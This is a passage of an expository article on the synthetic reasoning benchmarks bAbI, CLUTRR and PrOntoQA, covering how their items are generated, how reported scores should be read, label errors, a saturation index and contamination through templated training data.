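# Saturation and contamination of the synthetic reasoning benchmarks bAbI, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA

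## The three suites and how their questions are generated

bAbI, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA are three tests of how well a computer system can reason about a short text. An item in any of them consists of a passage, a question about the passage and one correct answer. bAbI (2015) mostly concerns people who walk between rooms and carry things around. CLUTRR (2019) concerns family relationships, and PrOntoQA (2022) concerns categories and what belongs to them. Nobody wrote the items one by one. A program, the generator, produces them, largely by filling templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places or relations. Researchers call tests of this kind synthetic benchmarks.

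Many language models now score near the maximum on these suites, and it is not obvious how to interpret such scores. A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. The models may also have seen the test items, or equivalent material, during training, which is called contamination. Generated tests make contamination easy because a program that produces test questions can also produce training questions. Judging either problem requires some knowledge of how the questions are generated.

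Generating questions by program has several advantages. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, the paper that introduced bAbI, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) noted that a single question on a test such as a school science exam may require several skills at once, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to and knowing an everyday fact, so a wrong answer does not show which skill was missing. A generator can produce a practically unlimited number of questions that each need little more than one skill, and changing its settings can make them harder. Because the program builds the situation each question is about, it can also supply the correct answer. In *Dyna-bAbI*, a later rebuilding of the bAbI generator, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) judged that collecting stories from people at the necessary scale and level of annotation would be prohibitively expensive.

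A benchmark like bAbI is split into training data and test data. The model learns from the training items, whose answers it receives, and researchers then measure its accuracy on the separate test items. The test items are in-distribution if the same generator made both parts with the same settings, and out-of-distribution if the settings differ, for instance because the test stories are longer. In 2015 researchers typically trained a small model from scratch on the training items. Later they often fine-tuned a model that had already learned from a large amount of general text, which means they continued its training on the benchmark's items.

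### bAbI

Every bAbI item comes from a small simulated world, which Weston and colleagues compare to a classic text adventure game. A task typically has four people, six places and three objects, each with its own state. A person has a location, may be carrying something and may be hungry. An object has a size and a colour, and a place has neighbours to the north or the east. People can go somewhere, get or drop an object, give it to someone else and take a few other actions. The simulator rules out actions that make no sense, such as picking up an object that someone else is holding. Some of the people follow rules, such as looking for food when hungry. Otherwise the program picks valid actions at random.

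As an illustration, Weston and colleagues give a run of three commands: *joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football*. After these, Joe is in the playground with the football. The program can look up where the football is, and the answer is the playground, because an object shares the location of the person who carries it. A simple grammar then turns the commands into English. It has several synonyms for each verb, so *get* may come out as "grabbed" or "picked up", and *drop* as "discarded" or "left". One possible result, in the numbered layout of the bAbI data files, is this:

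```
1 Joe went to the playground.
2 Bob travelled to the office.
3 Joe grabbed the football.
4 Where is the football?    playground    1 3
```

The last line holds the question, the answer and the numbers of the supporting facts, which are the sentences from which the answer follows. A model may use these numbers as a hint during training but does not get them in the test. Here the answer requires chaining two supporting facts (Joe has the football, Joe is in the playground), and the sentence about Bob is irrelevant. Each link in such a chain is called a hop.

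The bAbI generator finds the supporting facts by keeping a running record of what a reader of the story could know so far, according to *bAbI tasks*, the README for its public code. Once the story has put John in the kitchen, a reader can infer from "John grabs the milk" that the milk is in the kitchen, and the program records that fact along with the actions that established it. The public code is a rewrite of the program that made the official dataset and cannot reproduce that dataset exactly, though its maintainers report very similar results with the data it generates.

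The suite has 20 tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. Tasks 1 to 3 are about locations and need one, two and three supporting facts. Word order matters in task 4, because "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" use the same words but have different answers. Task 7 is to count the objects that someone holds. Task 10 has statements like "John is either in the classroom or the playground", after which the right answer may be "maybe". Tasks 11 and 13 involve pronouns. In task 15 the passage states that sheep fear wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, and the question is what Gertrude fears. In task 16 Lily is a white swan, Greg is a swan of unstated colour, and the expected answer for Greg's colour is "white". Other tasks cover path finding, relative size and position, time expressions, and why a person went to the kitchen (hunger, in the sample). Answers are always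 a single word or a list of words, so they can be marked simply as right or wrong.

The simulation uses about 150 words in total, and some tasks need far fewer. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016), a breakdown of the data files, counts 19 in the first task: four names, six places and the words for five ways of saying that someone moved, plus "where" and "is". These names, places and phrasings allow 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 possible sentences, and every story in the task is made up of them. Stories vary much more in length than in wording. According to figures compiled by Tamari and colleagues, a question in task 1 follows an average of six sentences, one of which is needed for the answer. In task 3, a question follows about 52 sentences and three are needed, so the model has to find the relevant facts among many more sentences as well as chain them.

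For each task, Weston and colleagues used 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and they counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they called arbitrary. They wanted to test whether a model could learn the patterns from examples, although a programmer could also solve the tasks with hand-written rules or an existing question-answering system. To show how the tasks look to a model with no knowledge of English, they scrambled the alphabet, so that "John is in the playground" became "Sbdm ip im vdu yonrckblms". The scrambled task is formally the same, but a model trained on large amounts of internet text can use its knowledge of English on the unscrambled version.

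"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering", the paper that introduced bAbI, compares the tasks to software tests that each check one small piece of behaviour, and describes them as prerequisites for full language understanding. A model that fails a task will probably also fail real-world problems that need the same kind of reasoning, but a model that passes all 20 is not necessarily close to reasoning in general. The paper presents the tasks as a complement to real data rather than a substitute for it, and asks that methods that do well on bAbI also prove useful on real data. The 20 tasks were not expected to last. The simulator was released in the hope that researchers would keep building harder tasks to break each new generation of models.

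Tamari and colleagues found that the original bAbI code generated each task with its own hard-coded script and had no convenient way to adjust story structure or difficulty, and most researchers kept using the same fixed files. The official test sets are also all drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so none of them mixes, for example, the pronouns of task 11 with the object tracking of task 2.

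### CLUTRR

CLUTRR (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning) was a response to that gap. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) wanted a test that required models to combine familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. They chose family relationships, an old exercise in research on learning logical rules from examples.

The generator first creates a random family, with settings for such things as the maximum number of children and the chance that a person is married. At this stage the family consists of basic links, mainly between parents and children. The program then fills in grandparents, aunts, in-laws and so on from a table of sixteen rules, each of which combines two relationships into a third. In the paper's notation, one rule reads

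[sibling, X, Y] ⊢ [[inv-child, X, Z], [child, Z, Y]]

"Inv-child" is the inverse of "child", so it means parent. Under the rule, Y is a sibling of X if Z is a parent of X and Y is a child of Z. The rules don't specify gender, and the program chooses between "brother" and "sister" at the end based on Y's gender.

Next the program picks a target relationship for the model to infer. It replaces the target with two relationships that imply it, then replaces one of those in the same way, and continues until it has the desired number of facts, *k*. The story includes these facts but not the target.

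Take the target "Leon is Robin's brother". By the rule above, this follows if Roger is Robin's father and Leon is Roger's son. The program can break up the first of these again, using a second rule from the table: a sibling's parent is one's own parent. So it brings in Sam, who is Robin's brother and Roger's son. There are now three facts:

1. Robin's brother is Sam.
2. Sam's father is Roger.
3. Roger's son is Leon.

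In the published story, Roger is playing baseball with his sons Sam and Leon when Sam has to take a break to call his sister Robin. From the first two facts, that Sam is Roger's son and Robin is Sam's sister, a solver infers that Roger is Robin's father. Adding the third fact, that Leon is Roger's son, makes Leon Robin's brother. Sinha and colleagues count this as three steps, one per fact, although joining three facts takes only two applications of a rule. Step counts from different suites are therefore not quite comparable.

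A CLUTRR question consists of two names rather than an English sentence, and the model has to choose the relationship between them from a fixed list. The paper names 22 kinship terms, from "son" to "sister-in-law". Sinha and colleagues used pairs of names so that the wording of a question could not give away its answer.

bAbI's sentences come from a simple grammar, and an early version of CLUTRR was not much richer. Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, used two or three templates per relationship and padded the stories with sentences about people's jobs, hobbies or politics. The variety lay in the logic. For a family of three generations with three children per couple, they counted 20 distinct chains of relationships of length three and 978 of length six, before taking gender into account.

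For the 2019 version, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write short stories around one, two or three facts. Other workers reviewed the stories. The benchmark uses the 79% of the 6,016 paraphrases that passed review. The program removes the names to turn each paraphrase into a template, fills the slots from a list of 300 common first names, and joins several templates to make longer stories. The same template appears in two of the published samples, where a son who enters rehab for the ninth time at thirty is called Christopher in a two-fact story and Ronald in a four-fact one.

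The generator can also add facts that the solver does not need. Sinha and colleagues distinguish three kinds by how they attach to the chain. In the story above, a sentence about Robin's daughter would be an *irrelevant* fact, because it connects to one end of the chain and does not rejoin it. Facts that introduced Roger's wife and identified her as Sam's mother would be *supporting*, because they leave the chain and rejoin it, and could in principle provide a longer route to the answer. *Disconnected* facts are about people with no link to the chain.

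With free-form text, the program no longer fully controls what the story says. The post *LLMs can sanitize annotations!*, by a CLUTRR co-author, discusses a faulty item in which Henry is Kathleen's father, Kathleen is Howard's aunt and Howard is Wayne's father. The stored answer makes Henry Wayne's father, but he should be Wayne's great-grandfather, a term that is not on the list of relations. The post attributes such errors to bad templates written by crowd workers.

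The rules also allow inferences that don't always hold in real families. In one sample, Charles has a son named Christopher, Randolph has a nephew named Christopher, and the expected answer is that Randolph is Charles's brother. Randolph could also be the brother of Charles's wife, but "brother-in-law" is marked wrong. People seem to cope with this convention. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved every item they were given, taking about six minutes per item. Mechanical Turk workers under a time limit solved 85% of two-fact items but only 41% of six-fact items.

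Sinha and colleagues described the suite as diagnostic. Other researchers had shown that language models often exploited statistical quirks of a dataset, and Sinha and colleagues suspected that success on existing benchmarks came more from absorbing the statistics of language than from reasoning. *Introducing CLUTRR*, a plain-language summary by one of the authors, describes the aim as systems that draw conclusions from evidence instead of only extracting stated facts. The suite is designed to measure systematic generalisation, which is the ability to apply known rules in new combinations, and robustness to superfluous facts.

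CLUTRR results depend heavily on how researchers split the data. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers kept 20% of the paraphrases and 10% of the possible fact combinations out of the training stories. They also trained models on stories with two and three facts and tested them on stories with up to ten. The generator does not enforce any of these choices. The README of the public code, *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, lists four ways of splitting the data. The default uses the same fact patterns and paraphrases in training and test, and the README labels it easy because of this leak. The hardest setting uses different fact patterns and different paraphrases in test. Two papers that report a "CLUTRR score" may therefore have run rather different tests.

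### PrOntoQA

By 2022, both the models and the way of testing them had changed. In few-shot prompting, the input includes a few solved examples before the question, and a large language model can often learn the task from them without further training. If the examples include intermediate steps, the model tends to write out its own steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

The practice raised a new question about whether the written steps were any good. Saparov and He (2022) built PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering) to find out, and described it in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They worried that a model taking existing tests might recall the answer from facts learned in its training text, or guess it from some giveaway in the question.

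Each item begins with an ontology, here a small set of categories and the relations between them. The program writes it in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their properties. "All cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)), which means "for any x, if x is a cat, then x is a carnivore". The three to ten categories form a single line from narrow to broad, and a category may also have a property such as being warm-blooded. The program then puts an individual into one of the categories and moves up the line one deduction at a time. Every step uses *modus ponens*, the rule that allows the conclusion "Fae is a carnivore" from "Fae is a cat" and "All cats are carnivores". The program stops when the proof has the required number of steps, or hops, which Saparov and He set at one, three or five.

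Most of the categories have made-up names, such as "wumpus", so that a model cannot rely on anything it has read about them. One five-hop item has a passage of 17 sentences about zumpuses, dumpuses and similar categories. The question adds that Alex is a zumpus and asks whether it is true or false that Alex is hot. The proof goes as follows.

| Hop | Statement in the passage | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
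| 1 | Every zumpus is a tumpus | Alex is a tumpus |
| 2 | Every tumpus is a wumpus | Alex is a wumpus |
| 3 | Every wumpus is an impus | Alex is an impus |
| 4 | Every impus is a dumpus | Alex is a dumpus |
| 5 | No dumpus is hot | Alex is not hot |

The answer is "false". The other twelve sentences are true in this world but do not help. For example, tumpuses are small, and every dumpus is also a vumpus, so a solver who reaches "Alex is a dumpus" has to choose which rule to apply next.

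One of the twelve sentences, "Every yumpus is hot", is a decoy. No other sentence mentions yumpuses. Without it, "hot" would occur only once in the passage, next to a "not", and a model could answer by finding that word and checking for "not". Saparov and He added a decoy to every item after they noticed that a model could get almost all the answers right when there was no decoy.

The program can list the statements in the order of the proof or in reverse. The example above has them in reverse, which may make it harder. The program can also replace the invented words with real ones. In the "true" version, the statements agree with the world, for example that cats are carnivores, and come from three ontologies that the researchers wrote by hand. The "false" version arranges real words at random, so a passage may contain "All mammals are cats". Comparing the versions shows how much a model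 relies on prior knowledge.

Every item comes with its proof, written out sentence by sentence as a reference chain of thought. The sentences are kept simple so that a program can translate them back into logic and check a model's reasoning step by step. The original experiments tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT without training them on the suite. Each input contained eight solved items followed by one unsolved item, and each combination of settings had 400 test items.

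Saparov and He considered their analysis of the reasoning steps, more than the dataset, to be their main contribution. They limited the analysis to one deduction rule, at most five hops, and simple sentences. They also suggested using PrOntoQA to train or fine-tune language models to reason better. Training a model on PrOntoQA changes what its later score on the benchmark means.

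## Reading a reported score and deciding whether the suite is saturated

The same model can score 92% or almost 100% on bAbI, depending on how its developers trained it. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a neural network that applies one layer to its input repeatedly, trained on either 10,000 or 1,000 examples per task, and either on each task separately or on all 20 together. With 10,000 examples, the network averaged 99.79% when trained on the tasks separately and 99.71% when trained on them jointly. With 1,000 examples, the averages were 95.45% and 92.22%, and the jointly trained network missed the 95% pass mark on five tasks. A reader therefore needs to know which training setup produced a score before judging whether the suite is saturated.

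### What makes two scores incomparable

Weston and colleagues designed bAbI around 1,000 training examples per task, but many of the near-perfect scores come from models trained on 10,000. Scores can also vary widely across tasks, which an average doesn't show. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) lists scores by task for the Query-Reduction Network, a small question-answering network. It averaged 99.7% with 10,000 examples and 90.1% with 1,000. With 1,000, it still scored above 98% on 13 tasks. Most of the drop came from a few others, such as basic induction (the task about the colour of Greg the swan), where it scored 47%, and path finding, where it scored 21%.

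Some systems also get help that others do not. In 2015, the year bAbI was launched, Searle and Bingham-Walker reported 99.4% in *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence* for a system that stores each story as a network of connected people, things and places. They had sorted bAbI's vocabulary in advance into classes such as "name", "item" and "place". They compared their system with the Memory Network of Weston and colleagues, a neural network that can look up earlier sentences. The Memory Network averaged 93.3% with a different kind of help, training data that marked the supporting facts.

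When a score comes from a system that includes a large language model, the main question is whether the model did the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested one version of GPT-3 on bAbI. It scored 80.3% with a few solved examples in the prompt, and 86.2% when those examples included worked reasoning steps. They then had GPT-3 only translate the sentences into logical facts, such as *go(Max, bathroom)*. A solver, which is a program that derives exact conclusions from facts and rules, worked out the answers using rules the researchers had written, and this combination scored 99.99%. On path finding, the three scores were 21%, 28.7% and 100%. The 100% is good evidence that GPT-3 could read bAbI sentences, but almost no evidence about whether it could find a path, because the solver did that step.

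The biggest difference between CLUTRR setups is whether the model receives the story as text or as a ready-made graph, in which each person is a point and each stated relationship is a labelled link. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) uses the graphs, with nine relationship types that ignore gender, so "son" and "daughter" are both "child". The text version has 22 kinship terms. A model given the graph doesn't have to read the story, and Minervini and colleagues named free text as an open problem for their method.

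A single "CLUTRR from graphs" figure would also hide the effects of input format, chain length, link order and superfluous facts. Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models*, trained a range of networks on chains of two to four facts and tested them on chains of up to ten. A recurrent network that read the links as a sequence averaged 97.2% and still scored 92.4% on chains of ten. The best network that processed the graph directly averaged 84.4% and dropped to about 62% on chains of ten. Li and Minervini warn that the sequence models are very sensitive to the order of the links and coped much worse than the graph models with superfluous facts.

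Chain length can change a CLUTRR score by tens of points. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the stories as text and write out its reasoning. It scored 89.2% on chains of two or three facts and 59.9% on chains of eight to ten. A researcher who tests mostly short chains will report a far higher score than one who tests mostly long chains, even with the same model and prompt. The choice of settings can also leak information. Minervini and colleagues tuned each comparison model twice, once on graphs with three links and once on graphs with nine. The models tuned on nine-link graphs never trained on long chains, but their developers chose settings that suit long chains.

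PrOntoQA scores depend on the number of hops, the order of the sentences and the version (invented, true or false categories). Its questions are true-or-false, so guessing gets about 50% right, compared with about 5% when guessing among CLUTRR's 22 terms. A score of 80% is therefore 60% of the way from guessing to perfection on PrOntoQA and nearly 80% of the way on CLUTRR. With the 400 items per setting that Saparov and He used, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points.

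### The scores from 2015 to 2026

The table gives accuracy throughout, converted from error rates where necessary. For one of its sources, *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a network layer that keeps a record for every pair of people in a story, and tested it on CLUTRR with graphs and with text as input.

| Year | Suite | Model | Protocol | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
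| 2015 | bAbI | Memory Network | 1,000 examples per task, supporting facts marked | 93.3% | Searle and Bingham-Walker |
| 2015 | bAbI | DANI | 1,000 examples per task, vocabulary sorted in advance | 99.4% | Searle and Bingham-Walker |
| 2016 | bAbI | Query-Reduction Network | 10,000 examples per task | 99.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2018 | bAbI | Universal Transformer | 10,000 examples, tasks separate | 99.79% | Dehghani and colleagues |
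| 2018 | bAbI | Universal Transformer | 1,000 examples, tasks joint | 92.22% | Dehghani and colleagues |
| 2020 | bAbI | STM, a network with two memories | 10,000 examples per task | 99.85% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2023 | bAbI | GPT-3 | Prompted, with reasoning steps | 86.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2023 | bAbI | GPT-3 and solver | Prompted, hand-written rules | 99.99% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2019 | CLUTRR | Recurrent network with attention | Text, trained, no superfluous facts | 58% | Yang and colleagues |
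| 2022 | CLUTRR | Recurrent network (GRU) | Graph as a sequence, trained on 2–4 facts, tested on 2–10 | 97.2% | Li and Minervini |
| 2023 | CLUTRR | GPT-3 and solver | Text, original data, no superfluous facts | 68.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2023 | CLUTRR | GPT-3 and solver | Text, corrected data, no superfluous facts | 97% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2026 | CLUTRR | GPT-5.4 | Text, prompted, 2–3 facts | 89.2% | Chen and Ma |
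| 2026 | CLUTRR | GPT-5.4 | Text, prompted, 8–10 facts | 59.9% | Chen and Ma |
| 2026 | CLUTRR | GPT-5.4 and rule checker | Text, prompted, 8–10 facts | 75.1% | Chen and Ma |
| 2026 | CLUTRR | Pair layer | Graph, trained, 5–10 facts | 100% | Mohsenvand |
| 2026 | CLUTRR | Open 7B model with pair layer | Text, layer trained, language model fixed | 64.6% | Mohsenvand |
| 2026 | CLUTRR | Best frontier reasoning model | Text | 73.2% | Mohsenvand, from other work |

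bAbI was close to its ceiling almost from the start. A system with advance knowledge of the vocabulary got there in 2015, and general-purpose neural networks followed within about three years, provided they had 10,000 examples. The prompted GPT-3 of 2023 looks like a step backwards, but it had seen only a handful of solved examples. The lack of newer rows fits a habit that Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: once a company's models do well on a benchmark, the company reports it less often or drops it. Researchers who still use bAbI often turn to harder descendants such as Dyna-bAbI and BABILong.

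CLUTRR is saturated when the input is a graph, but not when it is text. Mohsenvand's layer answers every story of five to ten facts correctly from graphs. From text, the best score Mohsenvand found for any system without hand-written rules is 73.2%, and two widely used 2024 models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, scored between 56% and 62%. Smaller models have even more room to improve, and *SLR* (2025) reports an average gain of 6.6 points on CLUTRR after training models on automatically generated logic problems. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have come out since Chen and Ma's tests and may well do better on the long chains.

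The table has no PrOntoQA scores, so we can't tell from it whether that suite is saturated. To judge that, we would need scores from successive models on the same version with the same number of hops.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in CLUTRR

A model can score below 100% because some stored answers are wrong. When Yang and colleagues first ran GPT-3 and their solver on CLUTRR, they got 68.5% on stories without superfluous facts, much lower than they had expected after the system solved bAbI. They attributed the low score to errors in the data, mostly bad templates and family graphs that violate common sense. CLUTRR's developers had meanwhile published corrected code, version 1.3, which Yang and colleagues used to generate 400 new items, 100 without superfluous facts and 100 with each of three kinds of superfluous fact. Accuracy on the stories without superfluous facts rose to 97%.

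The system answered 363 of the 400 items correctly. Yang and colleagues attributed 21 of the 37 errors to GPT-3 misreading the text and the other 16 to faulty items. In one faulty item, the labeled answer is that Bruno is Maryann's uncle, but a sentence added as noise refers to him as "her son Bruno".

Sixteen out of 400 is 4%, so someone who understood every story perfectly would score about 96% on this set. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because Yang and colleagues only checked items where their system disagreed with the label. They would have missed any faulty item where the two agreed.

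This ceiling applies to a solver who reads correctly. A model trained on items from the same generator can learn the generator's mistakes and score above the ceiling. Yang and colleagues found 107 wrong labels in the first 1,000 items of StepGame, a similar test about spatial relations. The best trained model beat their system on short chains, and they think it did so by repeating the errors. A CLUTRR score of 98% from a model trained on the suite may therefore be no better than 96% from a model that wasn't trained on it.

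Other labels are questionable but not plainly wrong, because in real families the stated facts can fit more than one answer. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) excludes the CLUTRR questions that depend on rules about step-relatives and in-laws. For 2,306 of the 2,307 remaining questions, the label matches the answer derived from the story's facts. A stricter subset also excludes questions that rely on a step that could fail for half-siblings, such as concluding that a brother's father is one's own father. This leaves only 330 questions, all with two facts, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, answered all of them correctly. Working from the graphs, Mohsenvand found only nine short stories in which CLUTRR's own rules lead to two different answers.

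These results suggest that the labels nearly always follow from the graphs and that most faults arise when the generator turns a graph into text. If so, the highest attainable score would be close to 100% for a model given the graph and several points lower for one given the story. The highest attainable score on stories may also fall as chains get longer, since a longer story joins more templates and is more likely to include a faulty one.

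Faulty labels are unlikely to explain most of GPT-5.4's 40-point shortfall on the longest chains. Chen and Ma built a checker that compares each reasoning step with a table of kinship rules, corrects the step if it breaks a rule, and lets the model continue from there. This raised GPT-5.4 from 59.9% to 75.1% on chains of eight to ten facts, so about 15 points of the shortfall came from steps that the table could correct. However, Chen and Ma checked the table against CLUTRR's rules and filled in whatever was missing, so a "corrected" step may sometimes have been a reasonable one that CLUTRR doesn't accept, such as "brother-in-law" where its rules give "brother".

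### A definition and an index of saturation

Deveci and Ataman count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By this standard, 27 of the 52 benchmarks they examined are saturated. The rule is easy to apply but does not account for whether the benchmark can still distinguish between models. bAbI would have counted as saturated in 2015, when the Memory Network averaged 93.3% but got 64% of the path-finding questions wrong.

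Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, start by comparing models instead. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead. The definition doesn't use human performance, because models can reach the human level and still differ measurably from each other.

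Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it for a benchmark with *n* items:

1. Take the scores of the five best models, as fractions. Call the best *s₁* and the fifth-best *s₅*.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of each score with the usual formula for a proportion, SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*_eff). Here *n*_eff is an "effective" number of items, which Akhtar and colleagues set to √*n*.
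3. Combine the two uncertainties into one for the gap between the models: SE_Δ = √(SE(*s₁*)² + SE(*s₅*)²).
4. Divide the gap by its uncertainty: *R* = (*s₁* − *s₅*) / SE_Δ.
5. The index is *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the five models are tied, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index drops towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

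Ordinary statistics would use *n* itself as the effective number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues shrink it by taking the square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest ones would get tiny uncertainties and hardly ever count as saturated. The square root is a compromise between using the full size and ignoring size.

This choice matters a lot. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the best model gets one wrong (99.9%) while the fifth-best gets six wrong (99.4%).

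| Effective items | Uncertainty of the gap | *R* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| √1,000 ≈ 31.6 | 1.48 points | 0.34 | 0.89 (high) |
| 1,000 | 0.26 points | 1.89 | 0.03 (low) |

The scores are the same in both rows, but the benchmark is classed as highly saturated in one and not in the other. Even in the second row, the difference between the models isn't significant at the usual 95% confidence level, because *R* is 1.89 and would have to exceed 1.96. A direct count leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the weaker model misses the question that the stronger one misses, plus five more. If the models were equally good, all five of these disagreements would favour the same model about once in 16 tries, which is slightly more often than the usual cutoff of once in 20.

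A benchmark labelled "low saturation" may still be unable to separate the top models. A gap between their scores at the 95% threshold gives an index of about 0.02, and most of the "low" range lies above that, where the models are still statistically tied. The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root of the number of items to the full number, the ranking of their 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

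The formula also has no separate term for the second condition, closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models with similar mediocre scores get a high index. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, and they describe it as stagnated rather than solved. The same gap between models even gives a lower index near 100%, because the uncertainty of a score shrinks there. The half-point gap that gives 0.89 in the invented case would give more than 0.99 if the two models scored 80% and 79.5%.

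bAbI shows what this can lead to. Five of its best published averages are 99.99%, 99.85%, 99.79%, 99.77% and 99.70%. They come from different protocols, so this is only a rough exercise. With 20 tasks of 1,000 test questions each, the index is 0.68, or "moderate". With the full number of items it is practically zero. By any everyday standard, though, bAbI is saturated for models that train on 10,000 examples. The top system disagreed with only two labels, and Yang and colleagues judged both questions to be ambiguous.

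The problem is worse for a generated benchmark because whoever runs the generator chooses the number of items. In the invented case, using a million items instead of 1,000 would lower the published index from 0.89 to 0.03 even if the models' scores stayed the same. More items make a small difference easier to detect, but they don't establish whether half a point on bAbI matters. Extra items from the same generator also won't remove faulty labels.

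CLUTRR is not saturated under the definition when models work from text. On the longest chains, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 are three points apart, which is within the variation between Chen and Ma's test runs, but both score 60% or lower. Results from models that work from the graphs show that the kinship problems themselves are solvable, so 60% can't be the ceiling. An advantage of generated tests is that the program that made the questions gives an independent indication of what a perfect solver could achieve.

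A generator can also make harder items with little effort. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat an item as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and assume that such items become ever more expensive because they need scarce human experts. Their argument fits tests that experts write by hand. With CLUTRR, a researcher can generate longer chains by changing one setting, although this makes items harder in only one way.

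### Do templates make a benchmark saturate faster?

Templated benchmarks seem likely to saturate quickly, because their questions repeat patterns that a model can learn quickly. Akhtar and colleagues tested this idea and several others on 60 text benchmarks. They took most of them from reports that major AI developers published between 2022 and 2025, and added some to fill gaps, for instance in templated and multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as its age and how its questions were made.

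Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. In a model that combined all the properties, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone showed a modest trend that was not statistically significant, with 42.9% of the benchmarks from the past two years saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The formula for the index includes the number of test items, so a larger test gets a lower index for the same scores, and at least some of the association between test size and saturation comes from the formula itself.

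Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the other 46 either (*p* = 0.10). Akhtar and colleagues conclude that varied wording alone does not keep a benchmark useful for longer.

This weakens the belief that templates hasten saturation, but it can't refute it. With groups of 14 and 46 benchmarks, about half of them saturated overall, the difference in saturation rates has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. If the true rates were 65% for templated benchmarks and 45% for the others, a study of this size would usually fail to detect the difference. With so little data, a *p*-value of 0.10 is not evidence that the two groups are alike.

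The sample is also a poor guide to suites like bAbI. It includes none of the three suites. Akhtar and colleagues required up-to-date results for several models, and benchmarks from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of those reports. A templated test that saturated early and fell out of use would rarely qualify, so the study may have missed the cases that would support the belief. In the study, "templated" also refers to the wording of the questions, and a benchmark can have repetitive wording without being generated by a program that simulates a world. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample had low saturation, but they were recent.

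bAbI and CLUTRR themselves point to something other than templates. Both use them, yet one was nearly solved within three years while the other still defeats strong models in its text form after seven. CLUTRR has far more varied wording, but it also has longer chains than the models trained on, and it loses most of its difficulty once a model gets the graph. Two suites can't settle the matter any more than 14 benchmarks can. They do suggest that it depends on what a model has to do with the sentences, and on how much training data of the same kind it has had.

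### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not a fault in itself. If a benchmark validly tests a clearly defined skill and the top models all score near its ceiling, they have probably mastered the skill. Saturation becomes a problem when the models still differ in ways that matter and the test is too small, too easy or too narrow to reveal those differences.

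The favorable interpretation of saturation on bAbI is close to what its designers had in mind when they called the tasks prerequisites. If every serious model can track who is holding the football, a test of that ability has served its purpose and isn't needed to rank the models.

The scores alone can't show that this reading is correct. Five models would all score 99.8% whether they had learned to track the football, picked up some regularity in the stories, or seen the answers through contamination. The training protocol helps narrow the possibilities. A high score from a model trained on 10,000 examples per task shows that the task can be learned from examples of the same kind, while 99.8% from a model that has never trained on anything like bAbI shows much more. For most large language models, finding out which case applies takes some work.

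## How templated questions come to be covered by training data

A model that trains on bAbI and then scores 99% on it has done what the suite's designers intended. Weston and colleagues describe each task as self-contained, meaning that its own training data should contain all the common-sense knowledge and reasoning that its test requires. They contrast this with MCTest, a collection of 660 stories with questions, whose training set they considered too small to teach everything in its test. A model that has trained on enough items of the same kind will encounter little that is new in a self-contained test.

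### How little there is to learn

CLUTRR has the most varied wording of the three suites, but its logic fits in a small table. Sinha and colleagues print sixteen rules.

| Result | Combinations that give it |
|---|---|
| Grandchild | child's child, spouse's grandchild, grandchild's sibling |
| Grandparent | parent's parent, sibling's grandparent |
| Child | child's sibling, spouse's child |
| Parent | sibling's parent, child's grandparent |
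| Sibling | parent's child, sibling's sibling, child's uncle or aunt |
| Son- or daughter-in-law | child's spouse |
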